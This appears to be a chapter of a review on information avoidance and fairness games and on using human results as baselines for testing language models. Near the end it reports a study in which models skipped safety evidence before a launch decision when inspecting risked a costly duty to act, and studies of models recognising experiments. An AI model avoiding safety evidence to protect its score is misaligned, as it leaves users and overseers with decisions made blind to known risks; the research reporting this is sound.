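Before the main study, the same team tried to repeat the basic effect with 116 pairs, 55 with the payoffs visible and 61 with them hidden, and recorded a failed replication in the registry. A second attempt succeeded. The first had far fewer than the 140 or so choosers per condition that a replication needs, so it is weak evidence about whether the effect exists. Grossman and Hua add that minor changes in wording had large effects in pilot studies, which makes it hard to say what would count as an exact copy of the game.

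Moradi and Nesterov (2018), in *Moral Wiggle Room Reverted*, let some dictators learn the recipient's payoffs after seeing which option paid themselves more, and others only before. More people avoided the information when they did not yet know their own best option. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people avoid information to excuse a selfish choice, because someone who doesn't yet know which option is tempting has less to excuse. A dictator who plans ahead might also avoid the information early, but should have no stronger reason to do so than one who already knows which option pays more.

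Thinking about other people also seems to reduce avoidance. Before making their own decision, participants in Hua's *I Didn't Know Either* (2025) predicted how often others had looked. According to Grossman and Hua, this greatly reduced avoidance, for reasons that are still unclear.

These results change the human baseline for AI agents. A tester who asks an agent in writing whether it wants to see the other player's payoffs is requiring it to choose, and people who are required to choose avoid the information about 21% to 25% of the time. An agent that declines 25% of the time is therefore behaving like people who faced the same question, though it would look unusually considerate next to the average avoidance rate of 45%.

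### The case for excuses

Inattention can't explain all avoidance, because avoidance responds to incentives and someone who never read the screen would not. Grossman and Hua's review reports that people avoid the information less when fairness costs them less, as we would expect if they are looking for an excuse not to pay for it. Avoidance also changes when the selfish option is unlikely to do harm.

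Not knowing the effects of a choice also works as an excuse to other people. Exley and Kessler cite evidence that observers judge a selfish choice more harshly when the chooser knew its effects than when the chooser had avoided finding out. This gives choosers a reason to avoid the information, though it doesn't show that they anticipate how others will judge them.

Momsen and Ohndorf (2023), in *Information avoidance*, had participants choose between options that combined a payment to themselves with a donation to a Red Cross fund for Covid-19. They argue that inattention alone cannot explain the avoidance, and link self-serving and prosocial avoidance to people's political attitudes. There is no obvious reason for inattention to vary with politics. Exley and Kessler also find that some people avoid information for the sake of their image, so the disagreement is about how many people do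 this.

In *Identity as Self-Image*, Bénabou and Henkel (2025) draw on laboratory, online and field experiments to argue that people avoid information and decisions, and adjust their memories and beliefs, to protect what they think of themselves. If self-image works this way in many settings, it probably does in the hidden-payoff game too, but estimating how much of the avoidance it explains in any one game requires controls within that game.

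The experiment by Grossman and colleagues added a third person who could reveal the recipient's payoffs whether or not the dictator wanted to know them. Almost half of the dictators tried to avoid the information but were shown it anyway. Most of these dictators then changed their choice to help the recipient, even at their own expense. So most of them were not simply selfish, but the result doesn't show whether they had avoided the information deliberately or just skimmed the screen, because a generous person would have changed their choice in either case.

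People sometimes avoid information for a generous reason. In a few experiments, people declined to learn their own payoffs so that they would not be tempted away from a kind choice. Grossman and Hua describe this behaviour as rare and fragile.

### The same people in different situations

Tho Pesch and colleagues followed 878 online participants over about ten days to compare each person's choices across situations. In one, participants divided money between themselves and a charity. In another, they chose between a fair and an efficient split for two charities. In the last, one charity received the same donation under both options and the other received more under one of them, so there was no trade-off. Participants faced each situation both with all payoffs visible and with some hidden.

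| Situation | Didn't look | Change in choices when people could avoid looking |
|---|---|---|
| Own money against a charity | 22.5% | 12.1 points more selfish |
| Two charities, fair against efficient | 20.4% | 12.5 points more efficient |
| Two charities, one option plainly better | 13.5% | 5.7 points more for the worse option |

People avoided the information almost as often when their own money was not involved, and the option to avoid it changed their choices by just as much. Under Exley and Kessler's method, image would account for only 9% of the avoidance in the first row.

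When individuals are analyzed, the share of avoidance that fits excuse-making is higher, at 21%, or roughly one participant in twenty. People who skipped the information only when their own money was at stake made 41% of the avoidance decisions in that situation. Of these people, 52% had been generous when the payoffs were visible and turned selfish when they could avoid looking, as the excuse account predicts. People who avoided the information in every situation made another 33% of the decisions, which suggests inattention, and people who skipped it whenever there was a trade-off made 19%.

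This method fixes the weakness in the control version because it leaves out people who were selfish all along. But each person made only one decision of each kind, so a single lapse of attention can look like a motive. Among people who avoided information at least once, 30% did so only when their own money was at stake, and 16% did so only when choosing between a fair and an efficient split. Wanting an excuse to be selfish can't explain the 16%. Tho Pesch and colleagues suspect that these participants, who were unusually prosocial, found it hard to choose between two decent options. If they were instead just inattentive, similar lapses could account for about half of the 30% who seemed to want an excuse.

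The personality measures do support the excuse account. Participants who were generous only when the payoffs were visible scored between the consistently generous and the consistently selfish on a standard measure of concern for others, and people in that middle group should feel the conflict most. However, the avoidance rate was about half the usual level, so the shares may not carry over to the ordinary game. The rate was low partly because people avoided less in later rounds and less prosocial participants tended to drop out.

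### An explanation without fixed terms

Dana, Weber and Kuang did not present their explanation as a theory with defined terms. They wrote interchangeably about excuses, people not feeling compelled to give, and fairness norms that bind less strongly. They allowed that other mechanisms might be at work, and they left open whether people want to look fair to others or to themselves.

Dana, Weber and Kuang's definition of moral wiggle room doesn't cover all of their own treatments. It requires the link between a choice and its result to be unclear, but when two dictators share a recipient, a recipient who gets $1 knows that both chose selfishly. If a new study of that treatment found no effect, it would be unclear whether the study had failed to replicate moral wiggle room or had tested something else, such as shared responsibility. The trust game in which van der Weele and colleagues found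 no effect is similarly hard to interpret, because Dana, Weber and Kuang don't specify whether their account applies when people are returning a favour.

Each version of the claim therefore needs its own test.

| Claim | Result that would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the payoffs makes people less generous | No fall in large studies | Falls in most studies |
| People avoid looking so as to seem fair to others | An audience makes no difference | Publicity made almost no difference to generosity across 20 countries |
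| People avoid looking so as to seem fair to themselves | As much avoidance with others' money as with their own | 15 points less in Exley and Kessler, 2 points less in tho Pesch and colleagues |
| Selfishness is more acceptable when the chooser doesn't know its effects | Observers judge both cases alike | Observers are more lenient towards people who didn't look |

A study can confirm the claim in the first row and contradict the one in the third, so researchers who hadn't chosen between them beforehand could report either a success or a failure. Only the first claim has a human result reliable enough to test an AI agent against, and a match would not show why the agent acted as it did.

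### Separating excuses from inattention

The most useful experiment would have each person choose several times, some days apart, with the payoffs visible and hidden, and with either their own money or only other people's at stake. Someone who uses not knowing as an excuse would be generous when the payoffs are visible, and would reveal hidden payoffs when only other people's money is at stake but not when their own is. Repeating each decision would show how often people switch at random, and researchers could subtract the share of people who fit this pattern by chance from the share who appear to be making excuses.

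After choosing, participants would answer a paid question about what the reveal button could have shown. People who had skimmed the screen would do little better than guess, while people avoiding an awkward fact would have to know there might be one. If most participants who didn't press the button failed this question, inattention would explain most of the avoidance.

Half of the participants would have to choose actively whether to look, on a separate screen from the one where they divide the money, and half would see the ordinary single screen. If different people played each version, researchers would need about 900 people per condition for a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the chooser's own money half as large as the 15 points Exley and Kessler found. Exley and Kessler had about 200 or fewer per condition in each study. Running part of the experiment with students in a laboratory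 would show whether online workers are unusually careless. If the students paid attention and still looked less often when their own money was at stake, the excuse account would explain more of the avoidance than the online studies suggest.

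## How the results vary with country, stakes and payment

Average gifts, rejection rates and punishment in the four games all depend on the country, the sum of money, how the experimenters pay and who takes part, so no single number describes how people play any of the games. Some patterns within each game vary much less. For example, wherever responders reject more than a few ultimatum offers, they reject low offers more often than even ones.

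### Fifteen societies outside the university

The largest differences come from experiments that anthropologists and economists ran in small-scale societies. *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) describes ultimatum games in 15 such societies of foragers, herders and farmers. Average offers ranged from 26% of the sum among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the Lamalera, who are whale hunters in Indonesia.

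Responders differed even more. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers they received and the Aché of Paraguay all 51, although about half of the offers in each group were 30% or less. The Machiguenga made mostly low offers and rejected one. Hadza foragers in Tanzania rejected about a quarter of all offers. The Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea also refused some offers of more than half, perhaps because a large gift there puts the receiver in the giver's debt.

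An AI agent that accepted every low offer would look very much like the Tsimane and unlike American students. But people in every society studied departed from purely selfish play, in which proposers would offer almost nothing.

*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich and others, 2006) reported the project's next round, which covered 1,762 adults in 15 populations on five continents and added the third-party punishment game. In every population, people became more willing to pay to punish as the split became less equal. The amount of punishment varied substantially between populations, and those that punished more also gave more.

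The second round used the strategy method, whereas responders in the first mostly answered real offers. The method raises rejection rates, which may partly explain why every population in the second round punished to some degree, when several in the first had rejected almost nothing. Children also show a common pattern with local variation. ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020) describes an experiment with children aged 4 to 14 in six societies, in which third-party punishment developed in similar ways and responded to social norms.

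### Rich countries and poor countries

Between 2001 and 2010 the field teams found that people in societies that buy and sell more in markets offered more in both the dictator and ultimatum games. François Cochard and his co-authors found something close to the opposite for dictators in *Social preferences across different populations*, published in final form in 2021. They pooled 96 ultimatum results and 144 dictator results, each set from about 30 countries. They included only plain versions of the games, with anonymous players, at least eight possible splits and at least $4 of real money.

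Even among these similar experiments, average gifts in the dictator game ranged from 6% to 47%, and average ultimatum offers from 25% to 57%. A simple average of the 144 dictator results is 25%, but the estimate rises to 31% when the model gives more weight to precise studies and accounts for publication bias.

The team then used national income, poverty and similar statistics to estimate what people would give in the least and most developed countries in the data. The gaps in the table are calculated from unrounded figures.

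| Experiments | Development | Ultimatum offer | Dictator gift | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | least | 42% | 36% | 6 points |
| All | most | 38% | 21% | 18 points |
| Laboratory | least | 44% | 30% | 14 points |
| Laboratory | most | 38% | 20% | 18 points |
| Field | least | 41% | 36% | 5 points |
| Field | most | 35% | 26% | 8 points |

Ultimatum offers barely change with development, while gifts in the dictator game fall by about 16 points. In the least developed countries, ultimatum offers are 6 points larger than dictator gifts, with an interval of about −1 to 13 points, so the true gap could easily be as large as the gaps in much richer countries. The researchers conclude from the lack of a significant gap that people in the least developed countries may be giving out of fairness alone, but that is too strong.

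The comparison also mixes differences between countries with differences between experiments. Experiments in rich countries are mostly done in laboratories, nearly always with students, while those in poor countries are more often done in the field. Students give less than other adults in the dictator game, so rich countries would look stingier even if their populations were equally generous. Development still lowers gifts after accounting for whether an experiment was done in a laboratory or the field, but by about 10 points instead of 16. The researchers want more laboratory studies in poor countries before drawing a firm conclusion.

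These results conflict with those of the field teams partly because the two groups compared different things. Henrich and his co-authors ran a common set of games in villages and camps and measured how much each community traded. Cochard and his co-authors had to give every experiment in a country the same national score, and we can learn little about a Tsimane village from a score for Bolivia. Giving could rise with market trade among small communities and still be lower among students in rich countries than among adults in poor ones.

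Differences within one city can be larger than the estimated differences between countries. Nettle, Colléony and Cockerill ran dictator games with randomly selected residents of two neighbourhoods in Newcastle upon Tyne (*Variation in Cooperative Behaviour within a Single City*, 2011). On average, people in the affluent neighbourhood gave close to half of the money, and those in the deprived one gave close to a tenth. A tester who asks a model to answer "as a British person" therefore has no single British level of giving to compare its answer with.

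### Does cooperation with strangers vary?

Results seem to vary less between societies, however, in a related family of games called social dilemmas, where each player earns most by keeping their money but the group earns most if everybody contributes. Spadaro, Graf and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*, pooled 1,506 studies of these games from 70 societies. After they controlled for ten features of the studies, they found very little variation between societies, and grouping the societies by culture explained none of it. They reached the same conclusion about 41 American states.

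Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, found very large differences between countries. They included a simple cooperation game in an opinion survey of more than 50,000 people in 125 countries. Each participant was paired with a stranger from their own country, and if both paid to cooperate, a climate charity received a donation. Overall, 69% cooperated, but national rates ranged from 28% to 92%. With about 400 people per country, each national rate has a margin of error of roughly 5 points either way, so nearly all of that range reflects real differences.

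Andre and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the data in the earlier meta-analysis. About 85% of its studies used student or other unrepresentative samples, 80% came from Western countries, and the rules varied widely between studies. University students in different countries may resemble one another more than the general populations of those countries do. Statistical controls can also remove a real difference between countries if researchers in each country favour particular designs.

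The newer study's game involves a climate charity, so some of the 64-point range may reflect how much people care about the climate or trust charities, rather than how they treat strangers. The study is still better evidence than the meta-analysis of how countries differ, because its representative samples all faced the same decision. The meta-analysis is more informative about the effect of experimental methods, and it suggests that much of the apparent difference between places in published results comes from how researchers ran the games.

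Neither result applies directly to the fairness games. The 20-country hidden-payoff experiment also used the same design in every country, and generosity dropped again, but the size of the drop varied.

### Larger sums

Most people in these experiments divide about $10, and a common objection is that being fair costs them little. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) pooled 21 papers, with 3,233 participants, that compared smaller and larger real sums within the same study. Raising the stakes had almost no effect on the share proposers offered in the ultimatum game (0.02 standard deviations, interval −0.10 to 0.14). It lowered the share dictators gave by 0.14 standard deviations (interval 0.02 to 0.27).

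Gifts have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, so the average fall is between 3 and 4 points. A study needs about 750 dictators in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that small, and the largest dictator study in the pool had 292 in total. This helps explain why the early experiments reported that stakes don't matter.

The variance that Larney and colleagues report implies that the true effect of raising the stakes in a new study could be anything from a 4-point rise in giving to a 12-point fall. Larger increases in the stakes seem to reduce gifts more. The fitted line predicts a fall of about 11 points when the sum grows a hundredfold, but it rests on 18 results, few of which used such large increases.

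Proposers probably hold their offers steady because they lose more from a rejection when the stakes are higher. The meta-analysis doesn't cover responders, whose behavior does change with the stakes. *Raising the Stakes in the Ultimatum Game* (Cameron, 1999) reports experiments in Indonesia, where a research budget could cover stakes of three times the average participant's monthly spending. Responders there became more willing to accept a given percentage as the sum grew.

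Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes matter in ultimatum games*, had pairs of people in villages in northeast India divide 20, 200, 2,000 or 20,000 rupees, where a day's wage was about 100. The researchers designed the game to produce many low offers, because ordinary ultimatum games produce too few to show how people respond to them. As the stakes grew, responders became less likely to reject the same percentage, and rejections approached zero. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games* (2015), an outline of the experiment, reports one rejection in 24 at the highest stake. With so small a sample, the true rate could be as high as about 20%, still well below the 39% of online players who turned down 50 cents out of $2.

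Levitt and List would expect this change, but Fehr and Schmidt's model does not predict it. Refusing an offer of a quarter of the money cost 5 rupees at the lowest stake and 50 days' pay at the highest.

Proposers in the Indian experiment also offered smaller shares as the stakes rose, which seems to contradict the meta-analysis. But the difference was 0.27 standard deviations, with an interval that includes zero, and the experiment's design encourages low offers, which may exaggerate it. Most other high-stakes experiments did not find that shares fell as stakes rose.

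### Paid, partly paid and unpaid players

Economists insist on real payment because people give up nothing by being generous with imaginary money. Amir, Rand and Gal (2012), in *Economic Games on the Internet*, tested whether payment changes behavior in an experiment with 756 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks. Each worker played one of four games (dictator, ultimatum, trust or public goods), either for up to $1 or for worthless points.

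In the dictator game, unpaid participants gave 43.8% and paid ones gave 33.2%. In the ultimatum game, unpaid proposers offered 46.1% and paid ones offered 49.7%, a difference that was barely significant. Payment did not change the smallest offer responders would accept, but unpaid responders were more likely to answer inconsistently, for example by accepting a low offer and rejecting a higher one.

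Ultimatum offers exceeded dictator gifts by 16.5 points when people played for money, but by only 2.3 points when they didn't. This gap is the usual evidence that people make fair offers partly to avoid rejection, and the paper does not discuss what it means that the gap almost disappeared without money at stake. Each condition had only about 95 people, so the size of the change is uncertain by roughly 8 points either way, but the change is probably real.

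Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025) found in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games* that the size of the payment also affects the results. They recruited British participants on Prolific, another online platform, and assigned them to one of three groups: certain payment, a one-in-ten chance of payment, or a hypothetical choice.

| Sum to divide | Participants | Everyone paid | One in ten paid | Hypothetical |
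|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1 | 1,195 | about 42% | about 42% | about 42% |
| £5 | 308 | 31% | 42% | 41% |

With £1 at stake, payment made no difference to the average gift, and with about 400 people per condition the experiment could have detected a gap of 4 or 5 points. With £5, people who were certain to be paid gave 10 points less than those who were not. Brañas-Garza and colleagues suggest that participants treat both £1 and a one-in-ten chance of £5 as too little to matter. However, they ran the £5 experiment four years later, with older participants and without the other tasks that had come first in the £1 experiment, so the difference may not be due to the larger sum alone.

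Their £1 result also conflicts with the 10-point drop on Mechanical Turk, where the sum was about as small. The experiments differed in platform and year. The British dictators also knew they might end up as the recipient, while those on Mechanical Turk didn't know they would later play that role.

Paying only some participants is a common way to save money, and it seems less likely to change behaviour in the laboratory than online. *Shall we pay all?* compared full payment with paying a fraction of dictators and found very similar behaviour. Brañas-Garza and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Umer that found the same for student dictators. Their own £5 result suggests that this may not hold for online workers dividing small sums.

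Making the choices hypothetical changed the spread of gifts as well as the average. At both sums, unpaid people's gifts clustered more tightly around the even split. At £1, this was because fewer people gave everything away, not because fewer gave nothing. An AI agent that nearly always splits evenly may look unnaturally uniform compared with paid people, but less so compared with unpaid people.

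### An agent that is paid nothing

A language model receives no money, even when it is told it will, so unpaid human players are often the more natural comparison. An agent that gives 42% in the dictator game gives about 14 percentage points more than the pooled average for dictators, most of whom played for real money, but almost exactly as much as the unpaid British participants.

The same problem affects the contrast between games. Unpaid people on Mechanical Turk gave almost as much in the dictator game as they offered in the ultimatum game, and many of them would presumably have given less if the money had been real. A tester who sees an agent offer 46% and give 44% might conclude that it is fair for its own sake, whereas people only pretend to be, even though the unpaid people behaved the same way.

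Players' beliefs about payment may matter as much as the payment. In a third experiment, Brañas-Garza and colleagues told 299 people, in one of three wordings, that a £5 dictator game was not for real money, and asked them how likely it was that anyone would be paid. The share who believed there was no chance of real money was under 30% among those who read that the payments were "hypothetical", only 10% among those asked to imagine the situation, and 70% among those told directly that the money was not real.

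Giving followed a similar pattern. People who read the plainest wording gave 41% on average, and those who read "hypothetical" gave 33%. But the group that read "hypothetical" in the earlier £5 experiment gave 41%, so the question about payment, which came just before the decision, may have changed what people did. The 8-point difference between two runs on the same platform, a fortnight apart, also shows that a single average is weak evidence.

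Testers should therefore copy the wording about payment from the human study they compare with as carefully as they copy the rules. A prompt such as "You have $10" doesn't specify whether the money is real, and a model may interpret this differently from a person who has just signed up for paid work.

Testers can also change the stakes for an agent by typing a larger number, so the best human comparison is a study with imaginary sums. In *How Much Is Our Fairness Worth?*, Novakova and Flegr (2013) gave 524 students a questionnaire with amounts from about $1 to $10,000. As the amounts rose, the students reduced the share they would offer in both games and the smallest share they would accept. With real money, ultimatum offers hardly change with the stakes. An agent that lowers its ultimatum offers as the imaginary sum grows would match the questionnaire but not the cash experiments.

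An AI agent that spends a user's real budget is a different case, because its choices cost money that the user, not the agent, has to pay. The closest human counterpart is a person who divides money on someone else's behalf.

### Students, the public and online workers

In the pooled dictator results, students gave about 12 points less than other adults. Economics students may give even less. *Social preferences across different populations* estimates that they gave 4 to 6 points less than others in the dictator game when its model separates laboratory from field experiments, though the estimate is not significant without that separation. Cochard and Flage found that non-students are also more generous than students when the players must share a loss instead of a gain.

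Playing online seems to matter less than who is playing. Hergueux and Jacquemet (2012), in *Social preferences in the online laboratory*, randomly assigned people from one pool to play in a laboratory or online, with the same screens and the same sums of money. They judged online behaviour to be reliable. Random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison between ordinary online and laboratory studies, which usually also differ in participants and payment.

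Results differ between online platforms, however. Only about 10% of the British participants on Prolific gave nothing when dividing £1, compared with about 30% in an earlier Mechanical Turk study that Brañas-Garza and colleagues cite. The Prolific participants gave 42% on average, well above the 33% that paid workers gave in the 2012 experiment. Researchers who use online participants as a human baseline need to report the platform, the year and the sum.

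### The same person on another day

There is little evidence on whether individuals behave consistently in these games. Amir and colleagues mention earlier work that found high test-retest reliability among online workers, but that work mostly concerned questionnaire answers, such as a person's age, which are easier to repeat than a decision about how much of $10 to give a stranger.

Group averages change when people play again. In *Social preferences across different populations*, dictators in repeated games gave about 16 points less than those who decided once, though only four results came from repeated dictator games. Offers in repeated ultimatum games were only about 3 points lower. Offers also fell in the first ultimatum experiment when players returned a week later.

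Even if the published averages were stable, they would not show whether the same people give nothing each time. If 36 of 100 dictators give nothing today and 36 give nothing next month, they may be the same 36 people, in which case selfishness is a lasting trait. They may instead be a largely different 36, in which case many people are close to indifferent and choose almost at random.

This ambiguity affects any test in which one agent plays many times. An agent that gives nothing in 36 of 100 runs reproduces the human distribution, but that distribution comes from different people who each decided once, while the agent is one player whose choices vary. To know whether that variation is humanlike, researchers would need to bring several hundred people back after a few weeks to play the same game for the same stakes, and report how many changed their choice.

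### Features that hold up

Every measured level changes a lot with the setting. The most consistent results are orderings, such as which of two offers people reject more often, and whether a response curve rises or falls.

| Game | What changes with the setting | What holds up | Where it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | Average gift, from 6% to 47% in standard experiments | Gifts are smaller than ultimatum offers | The gap is about 2 points when nobody is paid |
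| Ultimatum game, proposers | Average offer, from about 25% to 58% | Raising real stakes barely changes the share offered | Offers fell in a questionnaire about imaginary sums |
| Ultimatum game, responders | Rejection rate at any given offer | People reject low offers more often than even ones | Almost nobody rejects when the sum is very large, or in some small-scale societies |
| Third-party punishment game | How many onlookers punish, and how much | Punishment rises as the split becomes less equal | The evidence comes mostly from the strategy method |
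| Hidden-payoff game | Avoidance rate and size of the drop in generosity | People are less generous when they can avoid the information | Its strength varies between countries |

The responders' curve is the most useful one because it has several points rather than a single difference. Among students and online workers, acceptance rises with the offer up to an even split, and in the classroom data it varied less between regions than the average offer did. Above an even split, acceptance may not keep rising, since the Au and Gnau also refused generous offers. The curve also flattens as the stakes grow, so a tester should compare an agent with it only at the sums people played for, which ranged from a few dollars to a few tens of dollars.

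The finding that onlookers punish more as splits become more unequal has wider geographical support, because it held in all 15 populations of the 2006 study. But it comes mostly from the strategy method, in which people state their response to each possible split, so it is a reliable comparison only for an agent that also sees the whole series of splits.

In Exley and Kessler's online experiments, generosity in the hidden-payoff game also dropped about as much at the original stakes as it did in most of the studies that used a tenth of those stakes. All the participants were paid. An experiment that randomly assigned people to play this game for real or imaginary money would show whether the drop is also the right comparison for an AI agent that earns nothing.

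## How AI studies use the human results as a yardstick

Most researchers who run language models through the fairness games compare the models with people from earlier experiments, and few test people on the same task. The choice of comparison can decide the result, because an offer that is generous compared with one group's offers may be ordinary compared with another's.

The practice grew out of a hope that models could replace human participants. In 2023 the economist John Horton argued that language models approximate human reasoning well enough to stand in for people in economic experiments, at a much lower cost. That year Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai had models play the ultimatum game. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that the models responded similarly to people, almost always accepting offers of half or more and almost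 never accepting offers under 10%. In 2024 Qiaozhu Mei and co-authors extended the comparison to the dictator game and several others.

Four newer studies each use a different kind of human data. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) compares models with the averages that textbooks and surveys quote. *Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026) uses Engel's meta-analysis of dictator games. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) uses a single experiment with very large sums in Indian villages. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compares people and models on the same task.

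| Study | Game | Models | Human data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Araujo and Uhlig | Ultimatum, both roles | 6 | Published averages | Average offers range from 7.5% to 68% |
| Ma | Dictator | 11 | Meta-analysis | Most models' gifts bunch at nothing and half |
| Polachek and colleagues | Dictator and ultimatum | 10 | One original experiment | Five models offer more when the other player can refuse |
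| Liu and colleagues | Third-party punishment | 4 | 1,159 people on the same task | Models punish more often and respond less to the cost |

### Published averages

Araujo and Uhlig varied the sum from $10 to $10,000. They also varied whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the other player was a person or another AI. GPT-5 mini offered the least, and the smaller of two Llama models offered the most. They conclude that models give up a large share of the money they could have earned, and more of it when the responder is human.

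That conclusion depends on Araujo and Uhlig's assumption that people accept any offer of 25% or more and refuse anything less, which lets a proposer keep 75%. By that standard, a model that splits the money evenly gives up a third of its possible earnings. But real people's thresholds vary, and at the acceptance rates given earlier, an even split earns a proposer slightly more on average than a 25% offer.

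GPT-5 mini came closest to textbook selfishness, offering less than 20% when it played for itself against a person. At the same rates, people would reject more than half of such offers, so it would probably earn less from them than a model that always split evenly. The criticism holds better for the models that offered well over half, since nearly everyone already accepts an even split.

### A meta-analysis

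Ma gave each model a random persona with an age, gender, income, occupation and personality type, then had it divide a sum of $10 to $100. The recipient was a stranger, a stranger the model would meet later or a friend, and in some versions the model could also take money. Ma reports that most models' gifts cluster at zero and at half the sum, while human gifts are spread continuously.

Human gifts also cluster at nothing and half. In Engel's data, 36% of dictators give nothing, 17% give half and 5% give everything. Humans differ from the models mainly in the remaining 42%, who give some other amount, as few models do.

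Ma also checked whether personas changed giving in the direction that human studies report, for example whether female personas gave more. GPT-4o matched the human direction on none of the demographic traits. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o is unlike people, because at least one of the human differences, the gender gap, is so small that a new human sample could easily show the reverse.

A model can also score well against a pooled distribution without behaving like people. Mei and co-authors compared how common a model's choice is among people with how common a real person's choice is, and found that the model's was more common on average. Suppose an agent gives nothing in every dictator game. In Engel's data, 36% of people make the same choice. A randomly chosen person's choice matches that of only about 18% of people on average, if we spread the 42% who gave something other than nothing,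 half or everything evenly over the other multiples of 10%. By this measure the agent would be twice as typical as a real person, although no group of people behaves like that.

*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reuses Mei's human data as a comparison for four models. Three models gave more than people in the dictator game, and three would accept lower offers than people in the ultimatum game. Both results depend on how much the people in Mei's data gave or would accept, so a different pool of people could change them.

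### A single experiment

Polachek and colleagues copied the wording and the stakes of the Indian ultimatum experiment and ran each model 150 times in every condition. Four models consistently offered more than the villagers and two consistently offered less. The other four offered more than the villagers at some stakes and less at others.

But the original instructions encouraged low offers, so a model that offers more than these villagers may offer no more than people do elsewhere. Polachek and colleagues also check whether the models' offers fall as the stakes rise, as the villagers' did, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell steadily. In the meta-analysis of stakes, offers barely changed, so by that comparison a model with stable offers would look more human than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

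The experiments in Indian villages didn't include the dictator game, so Polachek and colleagues extended the design to it. They tested whether a model offers more in the ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, than in the dictator game, where the other player can't. Half of the models didn't, and the researchers infer that these models fail to distinguish the two games. But unpaid people on Mechanical Turk also offered almost the same amount in both games, so models that do this may be acting like them. This wouldn't explain the models that gave clearly more in the dictator game.

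Copying an experiment into a prompt can also change the treatment. Some villagers earned money in a task before the game, and this didn't significantly affect their offers. The prompt only stated that the model had 493 rupees, and nine of the ten models then offered less. People who had read the same sentence might also have offered less.

### People on the same task

Liu and colleagues avoid most of these problems. Their participants watched a dictator divide 30 points, with splits from 15–15 to 20–10. An onlooker with 10 points could accept the split or pay 0 to 9 points to wipe out the dictator's earnings. The main study compared 1,017 people with 4,068 simulated participants from GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

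People punished more as the split became less equal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment jumped as soon as the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14 and then stayed high. Cost affected the models less, and GPT-3.5 punished more as the cost rose. o3-mini's odds of punishing were about 12 times the human odds, and DeepSeek-R1's were about 45 times. If people punished a fifth of the time, o3-mini would punish about 75% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 92%.

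Published punishment rates could not have shown this. In Zurich, for example, 60% of onlookers punished, but they faced a different price for punishing and could choose how much to take from the dictator. The people in the matched sample faced the same splits and costs as the models, so the difference in the shape of the curves is good evidence that the four models and these people play differently.

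The size of the gap is less certain, because participants in the main study rated their feelings before each decision. In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues removed the rating for some participants. Participants who rated their feelings punished more, and the increase was larger for GPT-3.5 and the two DeepSeek models than for people. Part of the gap in the main study therefore comes from the rating, which isn't part of the game. Matching also can't fix the study's design. The onlookers could only punish or accept, so the results give little evidence about whether people or models would rather help the recipient.

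### The missing hidden-payoff test

No published study seems to compare language models with people on the hidden-payoff game. The nearest test is in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026), which cites the moral wiggle room experiments as a source of predictions. A model decides whether to launch a system, for example in healthcare or fraud detection, and can first inspect evidence about the system's safety. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150 and a cancelled one earns nothing.

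In one experiment with 50 scenarios, four models always inspected the evidence when doing so was free and created no obligations. When inspecting cost 60 points, the rate fell to 33% for GPT-5.5, 18% for o3, 72% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The perfect score doesn't show that models are more willing than people to face awkward facts, because the information in this game is useful even to a selfish player. Suppose a problem exists with probability p and always makes the launch fail unless the agent finds it. Inspecting then avoids a loss of 150 points with probability p, so it is worth 150p points before subtracting its cost. At p = 40%, that is 60 points, which equals the cost of inspecting in the costly version. When inspecting is free, a player who cares only about points always inspects. The information in the hidden-payoff game has no such value to a selfish player.

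Tafveez also tested whether models avoid evidence that would oblige them to act. With free inspection, adding a duty to fix any problem, along with a threat of delay or cancellation, cut o3's inspection rate to 40% and Sonnet's to 90%. When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the threat of cancellation, the rates recovered to 86% and 96%. The threat to the score apparently mattered more than the duty. Without human results on the same task, it is unclear whether people would behave differently.

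### Games that the models have read about

Language models are trained on text that includes decades of writing about these games, so a model that offers 40% may be reproducing a number that appears many times in that text.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulation studies, had six frontier models read each study's instructions and guess what it was testing. They were right in 65% of cases overall and in about 95% of cases for ultimatum and dictator games, which implies that each model missed at most one of about 14 such studies. Earlier models were right in about 51% of cases in a pilot, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so newer models may not account for the whole improvement.

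A model may be able to name a game when asked without using that knowledge while playing it. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) tested whether recognizing an experiment affects a model's behavior, using other psychology experiments. In one, about a third of people go along with a group that gives an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120B never went along when the prompt presented a routine task, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. Replacing the lines with invented symbols cut that to 39%. Two Llama models almost never went along, with or without the name.

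Naming the experiment may work as an instruction to act like its participants, but prompts for the fairness games don't usually name the game. Another of Bose's results is closer to the usual AI test, where the game's content is familiar. With the experiment named and a sentence describing the agent as agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B conformed 46% of the time on the textbook version and 4% on the version with invented symbols. We would expect such a heavy dependence on familiar material if the model had learned about the experiment.

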